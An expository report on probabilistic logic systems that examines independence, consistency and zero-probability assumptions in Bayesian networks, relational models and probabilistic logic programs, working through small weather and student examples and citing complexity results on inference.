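# Independence, consistency and zero-probability assumptions in probabilistic logic systems

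## Possible worlds, probabilities of sentences and the three assumptions

A probabilistic logic system assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal logic. Ordinary logic treats every sentence as true or false, but much of what people want computers to reason about is uncertain. In the 1980s the pressing case was the expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, many of which held only most of the time. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) kept the logic but replaced each sentence's truth value with a probability between 0 and 1. When every probability is 0 or 1, the scheme reduces to ordinary logical entailment.

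Four well-known families of systems combine logic and probability. A Bayesian network is a directed graph of variables with a probability table for each variable. A probabilistic relational model extends this to databases, where all objects of a given class share one set of tables. A probabilistic logic program consists of logical rules plus facts that each hold with a stated probability. A Markov logic network is a list of logical formulas with numerical weights, and the probability of a world depends on the weights of the formulas it satisfies. All four depend on assumptions about which sentences are independent, whether the input contradicts itself, and what has probability zero.

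### Worlds and the joint distribution

An atomic sentence, such as "it is raining", has no logical parts. Longer sentences are built from atomic ones using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A possible world, which logicians call a model, is an assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence. This assignment also determines whether each longer sentence is true or false.

Each atomic sentence doubles the number of worlds, so n atomic sentences give 2^n worlds. Relations between named individuals also produce atomic sentences. With two people, Alice and Bob, the relation "blames" produces four, since each may blame the other or themselves. That makes 16 worlds, or 32 if worlds also differ in which person has which name, as they do in *Inference of Abstraction for Grounded Predicate Logic* (2025) by Hiroyuki Kido, a computer scientist at Cardiff University.

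A joint distribution is a list of probabilities, one for each possible world, that sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is then the total for the worlds where it is true:

P(S) = sum of P(w) over all worlds w in which S is true.

Nilsson applied this to any list of sentences, atomic or not. For example, the sentences "rain", "if rain then wet" and "wet" have eight combinations of true and false, but only four of them describe a possible world. No world makes the first two sentences true and "wet" false.

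We can also put rules on the probabilities of sentences directly, without using possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three rules: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. "Logical truth" and "cannot both be true" are notions from classical logic, so these rules presuppose that logic, which matters later when the report discusses contradictions.

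Specifying a joint distribution over n yes-or-no variables means supplying or estimating 2^n − 1 probabilities, since they all sum to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. Kido, in *Beyond the Generative Paradigm*, counts 31 for five variables about the weather and 1,073,741,823 for thirty. Independence assumptions exist largely to reduce the number of probabilities needed.

With two atomic sentences there are only three numbers to find, and a small data set can illustrate them. The following example, from Kido (2024), *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Symbolic Reasoning from Data*, has ten observations of whether rain fell and whether the ground was wet. Each observation counts for one tenth.

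| World | Rain | Wet | Observations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | false | false | 4 | 0.4 |
| Wet only | false | true | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rain only | true | false | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | true | true | 3 | 0.3 |

Rain is true in two of these worlds, so P(rain) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Similarly, P(wet) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Rain and wet are both true in only one world, so P(rain and wet) = 0.3.

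The probability of "rain and wet" does not follow from the probabilities of "rain" and "wet". Suppose the four worlds had probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 instead, in the order of the table. "Rain" would still have probability 0.4 and "wet" 0.5, but "rain and wet" would have probability 0. The truth value of "rain and wet" does follow from the truth values of "rain" and "wet", but finding its probability requires either more data or an assumption.

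### Conditional probability and independence

Conditional probability describes how the figures change once some sentence becomes certain. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *9.1 Probability* (2023) derives it from worlds in two steps. Set the probability of every world where the evidence is false to 0, then multiply the remaining probabilities by whatever constant makes them sum to 1 again. For evidence B that constant is 1/P(B), and the result is a ratio:

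P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

In the table, learning that it rained eliminates the worlds "neither" and "wet only", leaving two worlds with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing both by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.25 and 0.75, so P(wet | rain) = 0.75.

The sentence "if rain then wet" has probability 0.9, which differs from the conditional probability of wet ground given rain. In classical logic the sentence is false only when it rains and the ground stays dry, which happened in one of the ten observations. Six of the nine observations that make it true had no rain. The systems use both kinds of probability, so someone who asks an expert "how sure are you that rain makes the ground wet?" has to decide which of the two the expert meant.

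Two sentences are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, or equivalently if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Rain and wet fail this test. The product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the table has 0.3. Conditional independence is the same idea with a third sentence already settled. A is independent of B given C when

P(A | B and C) = P(A | C),

or, in the form of a product, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

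Kido gives an example with a third atomic sentence, "the temperature is high". One might assume that, once we know whether it rained, wet ground gives no further information about temperature. Rain fell in four of the ten observations, and the ground was wet in three of those four. If k of the four rainy observations were also hot, exact independence would require 3k/4 observations to be rainy, hot and wet, which is a whole number only when k is 0 or 4. So the assumption could hold exactly in these data only if all the rainy observations were hot or none were.

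Kido concludes that anyone who adheres strictly to data should not accept such assumptions, since they rarely hold unless someone alters the data or brings in expert knowledge. The arithmetic supports the claim that the assumptions rarely hold in data better than it supports the conclusion that they should not be accepted. Even if temperature and wetness were independent given rain, four observations would almost never split in the exact proportions that independence requires, so a mismatch in such a small sample is little evidence that the two are related.

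Any two sentences are conditionally independent given a complete world, because the world already determines whether each is true or false. Kido uses this fact, which follows from the semantics of classical logic and needs no further assumption. The four systems make a stronger independence assumption. They assume that certain atomic sentences are conditionally independent of others given only a few sentences, with the rest of the world left open, so that a product of small tables or functions can replace the full joint distribution.

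### Consistency, coherence and explosion

A set of sentences is consistent if at least one possible world makes all of them true. "Rain" and "not rain" are plainly inconsistent. The sentences "rain", "if rain then wet" and "not wet" are less obviously inconsistent. Any two of them are true together in some world of the table, but no world makes all three true.

Here, a set of probability statements is coherent if at least one joint distribution satisfies them all. Nilsson used "inconsistent" both for sentences that cannot all be true and for probability statements that no distribution satisfies, but neither kind of inconsistency implies the other. The sentences "rain" and "not rain" are inconsistent, yet P(rain) = 0.4 and P(not rain) = 0.6 are coherent because the table satisfies them. The sentences "rain" and "rain and wet" are consistent, but P(rain) = 0.4 and P(rain and wet) = 0.5 are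 incoherent. Every world with both rain and wet ground is a world with rain, so no distribution can make "rain and wet" more probable than "rain".

The term coherence comes from the theory of betting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out. Suppose someone treats those two incoherent numbers as fair prices. They pay 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if there is rain and wet ground, and they sell for 0.40 a bet that returns 1 if there is rain, which leaves them 0.10 down. Whenever the bet they bought pays out, so does the one they sold, so they lose at least 0.10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A set of prices permits a Dutch book exactly when it violates the rules of probability. Whether this proves that a rational person must have coherent beliefs is still disputed.

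An inconsistent set of sentences does far more damage in classical logic than one wrong answer. A conclusion follows from some premises, in the classical sense, if it is true in every world where the premises are all true. Contradictory premises are true in no world. There is then no world where the premises hold and the conclusion fails, so every conclusion whatsoever passes the test. Logicians call this explosion. A short proof reaches the same result by rules that look harmless one at a time:

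1. It is raining. (premise)
2. It is not raining. (premise)
3. It is raining or the moon is made of cheese. (from 1, since "A or B" follows from A)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (from 2 and 3, since ruling out one alternative leaves the other)

Textbooks usually credit the proof to the logician C. I. Lewis, but Hewitt (2022), in *Need anything follow from a contradiction?*, traces it to William of Soissons in twelfth-century Paris. Some logicians reject the step to line 3 and others the step to line 4, while Hewitt defends an older view that nothing follows from a contradiction. Logics that block explosion are called "paraconsistent", and a designer could use one, but the rules of probability given above start from classical logic.

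The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that computers commonly hold inconsistent information, because people make mistakes when entering data or because the data come from several sources. No general algorithm detects every logical falsehood, so cleaning the data first may not remove every contradiction. If one remains, a program that uses classical logic can derive both "yes" and "no" as answers to any question. The consistency assumption is that the input sentences are consistent and the probability statements are coherent.

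### Worlds with probability zero

A zero-probability world is logically possible but has probability 0 under the joint distribution. A joint distribution with no such worlds is called positive. The ten observations give a positive distribution, but only one of them supports "rain only". If the ground had been wet or the sky dry on that occasion, "rain only" would have had probability 0.

Kido works through such a case, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.3 in the order of the table. P(wet | rain) is 0.3/0.3 = 1, but "wet" does not follow logically from "rain", because a world with rain and dry ground is still conceivable. "If rain then wet" also has probability 1 without being a logical truth. Kido proves that if at least one world makes the premises true, and every such world has positive probability, then the conclusion has conditional probability 1 exactly when it follows logically from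 the premises. This equivalence can fail when some worlds have zero probability, and a system with such worlds treats regularities in its data as if they were laws of logic.

Worlds with probability 0 are hard to avoid. In the five-variable weather example of *Beyond the Generative Paradigm*, Kido marks a world as unrealistic if the grass stays dry when it rains or the sprinkler runs, or if the sprinkler runs in the rain. Those make up 16 of the 32 worlds. Once a world has probability 0, no later evidence can raise it, because conditioning only multiplies probabilities by a constant. Some philosophers therefore hold that anything that can happen should have positive probability. This principle, called regularity, is controversial.

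The more immediate difficulty is that conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability 0. In the altered table, P(rain and not wet) = 0, so someone who sees rain on dry ground and wants the probability of anything else must divide 0 by 0. P(A | B) is defined as the number x for which x × P(B) = P(A and B). When P(B) = 0, both sides are 0 for every x, so the equation doesn't determine a value.

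Conditioning on a contradiction gives 0/0 in any distribution, positive or not, because no world makes a contradiction true. Kido's *Inference of Abstraction for Grounded Predicate Logic* shows this for "Alice blames Bob and Alice does not blame Bob", where every term in the numerator and the denominator is 0. In classical logic, "wet" follows from "rain" and "not rain", but P(wet | rain and not rain) has no value as a ratio. Repairs for 0/0 exist, but each must take a value from outside the ratio.

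The zero-probability assumption is that nobody conditions on a sentence whose probability is 0. A positive distribution gives every consistent sentence a probability above 0, so the assumption holds for all of them. Without a positive distribution, the assumption fails if the user observes a consistent sentence that was given probability 0.

The four systems rely on the three assumptions to different degrees. A Bayesian network with complete tables always defines exactly one joint distribution, so its probabilities are coherent and it relies mainly on the independence assumption. A Markov logic network can contain formulas that contradict one another, as long as their weights are finite.

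## Conditional independence in Bayesian networks

In the graph of a Bayesian network, each arrow runs from a "parent" to a "child", and the arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable has a table that gives its probability under every combination of its parents' values. The independence assumption is that the variables missing from a table make no difference once we know the parents' values.

### From the chain rule to small tables

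The chain rule splits any joint distribution into a product of conditional probabilities, without assuming anything:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × … × P(Xn | X1, …, Xn−1).

This saves nothing. With five yes-or-no variables the factors need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, the same as the full table of worlds. The saving comes from deleting conditions. Put the variables in an order where parents come before their children, and keep only the parents in each factor:

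P(X1, …, Xn) = product over all i of P(Xi | parents of Xi).

In Kido's five-variable weather example, arrows run from cloud to rain, from rain to hot, sprinkler and wet, and from sprinkler to wet. The factorisation is

P(cloud, rain, hot, sprinkler, wet) = P(cloud) × P(rain | cloud) × P(hot | rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain).

| Variable | Parents | Numbers, chain rule | Numbers, network |
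|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | none | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | cloud | 2 | 2 |
| Hot | rain | 4 | 2 |
| Sprinkler | rain | 8 | 2 |
| Wet | sprinkler, rain | 16 | 4 |
| Total | | 31 | 11 |

Each deleted condition reflects an assumption about the weather or the garden, and some of these assumptions are doubtful. The table for "hot" leaves out cloud, although a dry overcast day is usually cooler than a dry clear one. The table for "sprinkler" leaves out heat, although people water their lawns more in hot weather. If the assumptions are true, the product equals the joint distribution; otherwise it is an approximation.

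The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, while the full table needs more than a billion. But a single variable with twenty parents needs over a million numbers. In *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, Zhang and Poole shrink such tables by also assuming that each parent makes a separate contribution and that an operator such as "or" or "sum" combines them.

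### Reading independences off the graph

The factorisation implies more independences than those used to build it. D-separation is a graphical test for finding them. It uses the paths between two variables, which can follow arrows in either direction. Each intermediate variable on a path is in one of three arrangements.

- Chain: cloud → rain → wet. Cloud tells us something about wet grass, but not once we know whether it rained.
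- Fork: hot ← rain → wet. Heat and wet grass are related through rain, and knowing about the rain removes the relation.
- Collider: rain → wet ← sprinkler. Here the effect is reversed, and knowing about the wet grass creates a relation.

As an example of a collider, suppose the sprinkler runs on a timer, so no arrow joins it to rain. Let rain have probability 0.4 and the sprinkler 0.5, and let the grass be wet exactly when at least one of them occurs. The grass is then wet with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Then learning that the sprinkler was on returns it to 0.4, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass.

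A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork variable that we have observed, or a collider where we have observed neither the collider nor any of its descendants. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. In Kido's network, both paths from hot to wet pass through rain as a fork, so hot and wet are independent given rain. This is the previous section's assumption about temperature and wet ground, and it follows from the network's structure without being stated separately.

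Geiger, Verma and Pearl explain in *d-Separation* (2013, first presented in 1989) that any independence the d-separation test finds holds in every distribution with the network's factorisation, and that any independence it does not find fails in at least one such distribution. Particular numbers can still produce extra independences, for example when two rows of a table happen to be equal, and no test that uses only the graph can detect those.

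An algorithm can find every variable that is d-separated from a given set of variables in time proportional to the number of arrows in the network. It can also identify which probability tables a query needs. In the weather network, P(hot) depends only on the tables for cloud, rain and hot, so computing it doesn't require asking an expert for the sprinkler probabilities.

It is much harder to determine which independencies two networks imply together than which ones a single network implies. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a distribution that satisfies two different networks over the same variables must also satisfy a given further independence.

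### Why the tables cannot contradict one another

Any way of filling in the tables of an acyclic network gives a coherent set of probabilities, provided each row is a probability distribution. The products are never negative, so we only need to check that they sum to 1. A variable with no children, such as wet, appears only in its own table. For any values of its parents, the probabilities of wet and not wet add up to 1, so summing over it removes that table from the product. We can repeat this with another childless variable until no variables are left, and the total is 1.

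This argument fails if the graph has a cycle. If rain and wet were each other's parents, their two tables would hold four numbers, and any three would normally determine the fourth. In the ten observations, wet has probability 0.75 given rain and 1/3 given no rain, while rain has probability 0.6 given wet and 0.2 given dry. If the 0.2 were changed to 0.5, no joint distribution would match all four numbers.

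*Generating Bayesian Networks from Probability Logic Knowledge Bases* (Haddawy, 2013; originally 1994) proves a similar result for collections of general rules that produce networks. The conditions include a ban on cycles and on two rules supplying tables for the same variable. The independences are also consistent with one another. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013; originally 1988) shows that every acyclic graph has some distribution with exactly the independences that d-separation finds.

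Once someone has filled in the probability tables, a contradiction can enter only through the evidence. If the tables make the grass certain to be wet whenever it rains, and a user reports rain and dry grass, that evidence has probability 0 and conditioning on it gives 0/0. If an expert cannot supply all the numbers, the incomplete network fits a whole set of distributions, which the report discusses later under credal networks.

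### Variable elimination and treewidth

Adding up the probabilities of the relevant worlds answers any query, but the number of worlds doubles with each added variable. Variable elimination avoids enumerating the worlds by summing out one variable at a time and multiplying only the tables that include it.

Suppose we see wet grass and want the probability of cloud. The following numbers agree with the ten observations about rain and wet ground. Cloud has probability 0.5. Rain has probability 0.7 with cloud and 0.1 without it. The sprinkler runs with probability 1/4 when it rains and 1/3 when it does not. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 after both rain and the sprinkler, 0.7 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone and 0.1 after neither.

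1. Eliminate hot. Only its own table mentions it, and each row sums to 1, so the table disappears.
2. Eliminate sprinkler. With rain, the probability of wet grass is 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.7 = 0.75. Without rain it is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3.
3. Eliminate rain. With cloud, the probability of wet grass is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.625. Without cloud it is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.375.
4. Multiply by the probabilities of cloud and no cloud, which gives 0.3125 and 0.1875. They sum to 0.5, the probability of wet grass, so P(cloud | wet) = 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625.

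No step produced a table with more than two entries, whereas direct enumeration would sum the probabilities of 16 worlds. Table size depends on the elimination order. Eliminating rain first would have required multiplying four tables and storing eight entries, one for each combination of cloud, hot and sprinkler.

*Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013; originally 1996) relates the time and memory needed for variable elimination to the graph. We first connect any two parents of the same child and drop the directions of the arrows. Eliminating a variable then joins all its remaining neighbours to one another, and the new table has one entry for each combination of their values. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we eliminate it, under the order that makes this number smallest. Time and memory grow exponentially with the treewidth but linearly with the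 number of variables.

A network shaped like a tree, where no variable has more than one parent, has treewidth 1. The weather network has treewidth 2, because rain, sprinkler and wet form a triangle. A fully connected network of n variables has treewidth n − 1, so it again needs the full table over all n variables.

Finding the treewidth is NP-hard, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014). This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that having few arrows is not enough to keep the treewidth low, because randomly generated networks stop having bounded treewidth while they are still sparse.

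### Inference stays hard

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises the reason, which is that a network can encode any formula of propositional logic. Each atomic sentence gets its own node with no parents and probability 0.5, and each "and", "or" and "not" gets a node whose table contains only 0s and 1s. The final node is true exactly in the worlds where the formula is true, so its probability is the number of those worlds divided by 2^n, where n is the number of atomic sentences. Determining whether this probability is above 0 therefore settles whether the formula is consistent, and computing it exactly gives the number of solutions. The problem is hard even though the atomic sentences in this network are all independent of one another.

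Approximate inference is also hard in general. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability to within a guaranteed, fixed margin of error below 0.5 is NP-hard. A margin of 0.5 is trivial, since the answer "0.5" is never off by more than that. Randomised methods do no better unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, published in full in 1996, shows that restricting the formulas often does not help. Even for some very simple kinds of formula, getting within a constant factor of the right probability is NP-hard.

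These proofs rely on tables with probabilities at or near 0 and 1. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a randomised algorithm that is efficient when, for each value of each variable, the ratio between the largest and smallest probabilities that the parents can give it is moderate. Huggins remarks that determinism causes the trouble. This is awkward for systems that combine logic with probability, because a strict rule such as "rain always wets the grass" is a deterministic table.

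Low treewidth makes inference efficient, and Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, asked whether efficient inference also requires it. They translated constraint-satisfaction problems, in which the task is to find values that satisfy conditions on pairs of variables, into networks whose treewidth is at most slightly higher. An algorithm that was fast on every network of high treewidth would then solve constraint problems faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that certain logical puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. The result covers algorithms that accept any network, so a method that exploits some other feature of a network might still be fast. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of inference in graphical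 models*, had similarly concluded, from a different hypothesis, that low treewidth is the only restriction on the graph that ensures efficient inference.

Later results mostly rule out other ways around the difficulty of inference. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) give reasons to expect that, if a recent conjecture holds, the memory needed must grow exponentially with treewidth, as well as the time. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) found that several looser versions of the problem, which practitioners had hoped were easier, are no easier in theory.

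Another idea is to replace a difficult distribution with a similar one that is easy to query. Leland and Choi (2025) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that finding such a replacement is NP-hard, even if the probability of an event may differ by almost 0.25 between the two distributions.

These are worst-case results, and many real networks are much easier. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) is inspired by programs that solve large logical puzzles in practice. It leaves the language unrestricted and guarantees speed only for problems that have a sufficiently simple proof, though nobody can say in advance which problems those are.

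### Counting the same clue twice

A false independence assumption can make a system far too confident. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

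Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely, so the odds of rain are 1, and a neighbour reports rain. If the report is four times as probable when it is raining, the odds become 4 and the probability of rain is 4/5 = 0.80. A second neighbour then reports rain, but only because the first one told them, so the probability should stay at 0.80. A system that assumes the two reports are independent given the weather multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives odds of 16 and a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. A third such report would raise it to 0.98. A Bayesian network can correct this error with an arrow from the first report to the second.

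The naive Bayes classifier has one class variable, such as "spam", and no arrows between features, so it treats every feature as independent of the others given the class. For images of handwritten digits with 784 black-or-white pixels, Kido counts about 10^237 numbers in the full joint distribution and 7,849 in naive Bayes. But neighbouring pixels are related even when we know the digit, so naive Bayes counts much of the evidence many times.

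The simple Bayesian classifier often classifies well even when its independence assumption is false. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) compared it with a decision-tree learner, a rule learner and a method based on stored examples. It was often more accurate than these methods across 28 standard data sets, including on data whose features clearly depended on one another. They explain that a classifier only has to give the right class the highest probability. In the example above, both 0.80 and 0.94 lead to the answer "rain".

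They also analysed a case with two equally likely classes and three features, where the second feature is an exact copy of the first and the third is independent of both given the class. Naive Bayes counts the first feature twice, so it squares that feature's likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 4 in favour of rain, naive Bayes picks the wrong class only when the third feature favours "no rain" by a factor between 4 and 16. At a factor of 8, the correct odds of rain are 4/8, a probability of 0.33, while naive Bayes gets 16/8, a probability of 0.67. If we describe each of the two distinct features by the probability of rain it would give on its own, and let both probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, naive Bayes picks the wrong class in just under 10% of cases, although its probability is almost never correct.

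Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the same pattern in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a correction fitted on separate data could repair much of the distortion. The uncorrected probabilities may be good enough for sorting email, but not for a doctor weighing a 5% risk against a 20% one, or for a logic system that uses them in further rules.

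### Does the best-fitting network assume anything?

Kido objects that independence assumptions are incompatible with putting data first, because the network that maximises the likelihood of the data is almost always fully connected and so encodes no independence assumptions.

Adding an arrow never lowers the fit to the training data, because the larger probability table can always reproduce the old probabilities. The fit stays the same only if the variables are exactly independent in the data, which almost never happens in a finite sample, even when the variables really are independent. A method that maximizes only the fit will therefore add every arrow it can, whether or not it reflects a real dependence.

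Statisticians usually handle this by subtracting a penalty for each additional number. One common score, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood for every number in the tables. In the ten observations, an arrow from rain to wet raises the log-likelihood from −13.66 to −12.80, an improvement of 0.86. The penalty for the extra number is 1.15, so the score is higher without the arrow. With twenty observations in the same proportions, the improvement would be 1.73 and the penalty 1.50, so the score would be higher with the arrow. An arrow between dependent variables improves the log-likelihood in proportion to the amount of data, but in large samples an arrow between independent variables improves it by only about 0.5 on average, while the penalty keeps rising with the sample size.

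A more direct test is to hold out one observation, fit the tables to the other nine, compute the probability they give to the held-out one, and repeat this for all ten. With the arrow, the one observation of rain on dry ground gets probability 0, because the ground was wet in the other three rainy observations. This makes the likelihood of the whole held-out set 0. A standard repair is to add 1 to every count before computing the probabilities. The two networks then score almost the same, with log-likelihoods for wetness of −7.885 without the arrow and −7.886 with it, so the ten observations do not settle whether the arrow belongs there.

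The problem is worse with more variables. If we fit a fully connected network to ten observations of all five weather variables, at least 22 of the 32 worlds get probability 0 because nobody has observed them. Elidan and Gould, in *Learning Bounded Treewidth Bayesian Networks*, similarly warn that an earlier method, which builds networks greedily, tends to overfit when data are scarce. Schlüter (2011), in *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning*, notes more generally that for networks with undirected edges, a fully connected graph can represent any distribution, but a graph that captures more of the true independences gives faster and more accurate inference.

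Kido's observation is therefore a good argument against choosing networks by likelihood alone, but a weak one against independence assumptions. It does not show how to find the right assumptions. *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* (2024) shows that finding a network with a small number of parameters is hard even when the full distribution is known and such a network is guaranteed to exist. Kido proposes computing directly from the stored observations instead of using a network, an approach covered in a later section.

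## Independence in relational models and probabilistic logic programs

A Bayesian network describes a fixed set of variables, so a school that uses one to model exam results would need a new network whenever a student enrols. Relational models and probabilistic logic programs instead use general rules about students and courses. Grounding applies these rules to every named student and course, which produces an ordinary joint distribution over possible worlds.

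### One template for many objects

*Learning Probabilistic Relational Models* (Friedman, Getoor and colleagues, 1999) sorts objects into classes and gives each class a set of attributes. A template lists each attribute's parents and gives the attribute one probability table. A parent can be another attribute of the same object or an attribute of a linked object. The user supplies the objects and the links between them, and the model assigns probabilities only to the attributes.

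Suppose that students may be diligent, courses may be hard, and each enrolment ends in a pass or a fail, which depends on the student's diligence and the course's difficulty. Alice takes logic and statistics, and Bob takes only logic. Grounding gives seven yes-or-no variables: two for diligence, two for difficulty and three for results. The probability of a world is

P(world) = product over students of P(diligence) × product over courses of P(difficulty) × product over enrolments of P(result | diligence, difficulty).

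The full joint distribution has 127 free numbers. A Bayesian network with a separate table for each variable needs 16, and the template needs six, however many students enrol. The drop from 16 to six comes from assuming that all enrolments with the same diligence and difficulty have the same probability of a pass, not from conditional independence. This assumption is false if one course has a harsh examiner. It also makes learning easier, because every enrolment in the database helps to estimate the same four numbers.

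Different students' results in the same course are not independent, because they all depend on how hard the course is. A method that treats each student as a separate sample would miss this dependence. Suppose each student is diligent with probability 0.5 and each course is hard with probability 0.5. A diligent student passes an easy course with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.6. Other students pass with probability 0.5 if the course is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. Alice then passes logic with probability 0.55. If Bob fails logic, the probability that the course is hard rises from 0.5 to 2/3, and Alice's probability of passing falls to 0.50.

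The number of parents can also vary. If honours depend on exam marks, one student may have two marks and another twelve, and no single table fits both. Friedman and colleagues therefore summarise the parents with an aggregate, such as their mean, maximum or number. This adds the assumption that honours are independent of the individual marks given the aggregate. If the aggregate is the mean, a student with marks of 20 and 100 has the same probability of honours as one with two marks of 60.

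### Cycles between objects

The ground network must be acyclic, because tables that form a cycle can be inconsistent with one another. A simple test is to draw the arrows between class attributes. If the arrows form no cycle, no ground network will contain one, whatever the objects and links.

This test rejects some harmless models. In Friedman and colleagues' genetics example, a person's chromosomes depend on those of their mother and father, so the attribute "chromosome" depends on itself. No cycle can arise among actual people, since nobody is their own ancestor. The user can therefore declare that a relation such as "mother of" never forms a cycle. The template is safe if every cycle in it uses at least one declared relation and no undeclared relation between objects. A model in which classmates influence each other's diligence still fails the test, because Alice's diligence and Bob's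 would depend on each other.

### When the links are uncertain

The original models take every link as given, so they cannot predict who will enrol in a course or which papers a new paper will cite. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Link Structure* (Getoor, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) relaxes this assumption in two ways.

With reference uncertainty, we know how many links there are but not which objects they point to. Giving every possible target its own probability would take too many numbers, and they would not carry over to a different set of papers. The model instead draws a topic for the cited paper, with probabilities that may depend on the topic of the citing paper, and then draws uniformly from the papers on that topic. This assumes that a famous paper is no more likely to be cited than an obscure one on the same topic.

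With existence uncertainty, the number of links is unknown too. Each possible citation becomes a yes-or-no variable, so a thousand papers give about a million variables. In an example by Getoor and colleagues, one AI paper cites another with probability 0.008, while the probabilities for papers on different topics are 0.001 and 0.003. In the model, citations are independent given the topics, although in practice a paper that cites a result often cites its sequel too. Even these simple models improved predictions of attributes on real data, because the presence or absence of a link is evidence about those attributes. Both versions assume that we know which papers exist.

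### Why the template misleads about independence

D-separation works on the ground network, but applying it to the template can give wrong answers. *Reasoning about Independence in Probabilistic Models of Relational Data* (Maier, Marazopoulou and Jensen, 2013) gives the example of a company where the competence of employees affects the success of the products they develop, and the success of products affects the revenue of the business unit that funds them. The template is a chain, competence → success → revenue, so applying d-separation to it implies that competence and revenue are independent given success.

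Now suppose that Roger and Sally both develop a laptop, Sally also develops a tablet, and the same unit funds both products. The ground network contains this path:

Roger's competence → laptop's success ← Sally's competence → tablet's success → unit's revenue.

The laptop's success is a collider, so observing it opens the path. If the laptop succeeded even though Roger is incompetent, Sally is probably good, which makes the tablet more likely to succeed and the unit's revenue likely to be higher. To make Roger's competence independent of the revenue, we must also know Sally's competence. The template has only one node for competence, so it cannot show this path.

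Maier and colleagues tested how often this matters on nearly 3.6 million pairs of variables from randomly generated models. In 56% of the pairs, at least one variable, such as "the competence of an employee's co-workers", had no counterpart in the template. Most of the remaining pairs were independent without any conditions. About 145,000 pairs were independent only after conditioning on other variables. For models with nine dependencies, the template was enough to find a suitable condition for 60% of these pairs when the model had two classes of objects, and for 43% when it had four. Failures are therefore common among the pairs for which d-separation is most useful, but not among pairs overall.

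Their solution is relational d-separation, under which two variables are separated only if they are separated in the ground network for every possible set of objects and links. Checking all these networks is impossible, so they build an "abstract ground graph" for each class. The graph for employees has separate nodes for an employee's competence and for the competence of their co-workers, and extra nodes for cases where two chains of links can lead to the same object. They can then check relational d-separation by applying ordinary d-separation to this graph.

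Maier and colleagues gave a proof that the method finds exactly the right independences, but Lee and Honavar (2015), in *Lifted Representation of Relational Causal Models Revisited*, found errors in the proof. The original graph did not represent all the ground networks correctly, so they corrected its definition. Any independence that the corrected graph implies is reliable, but Lee and Honavar showed that the graph still misses some, so a pair that it leaves connected may be independent.

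### Carrying a model over to new objects

A template is supposed to apply to objects that nobody has yet observed. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) examine when data can justify this and prove that, without further assumptions, data on observed combinations of objects never determine the probabilities for a new combination.

In the example, a car usually brakes if any of the signals that control it shows "walk" to pedestrians. In an alternative model, the car usually brakes if an odd number of those signals show "walk". The two models agree on every scene where each car has at most one signal. With two signals that both show "walk" and nobody crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. Similarly, data from a school where every student had taken one course could not distinguish "honours for passing every course"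 from "honours for passing any course".

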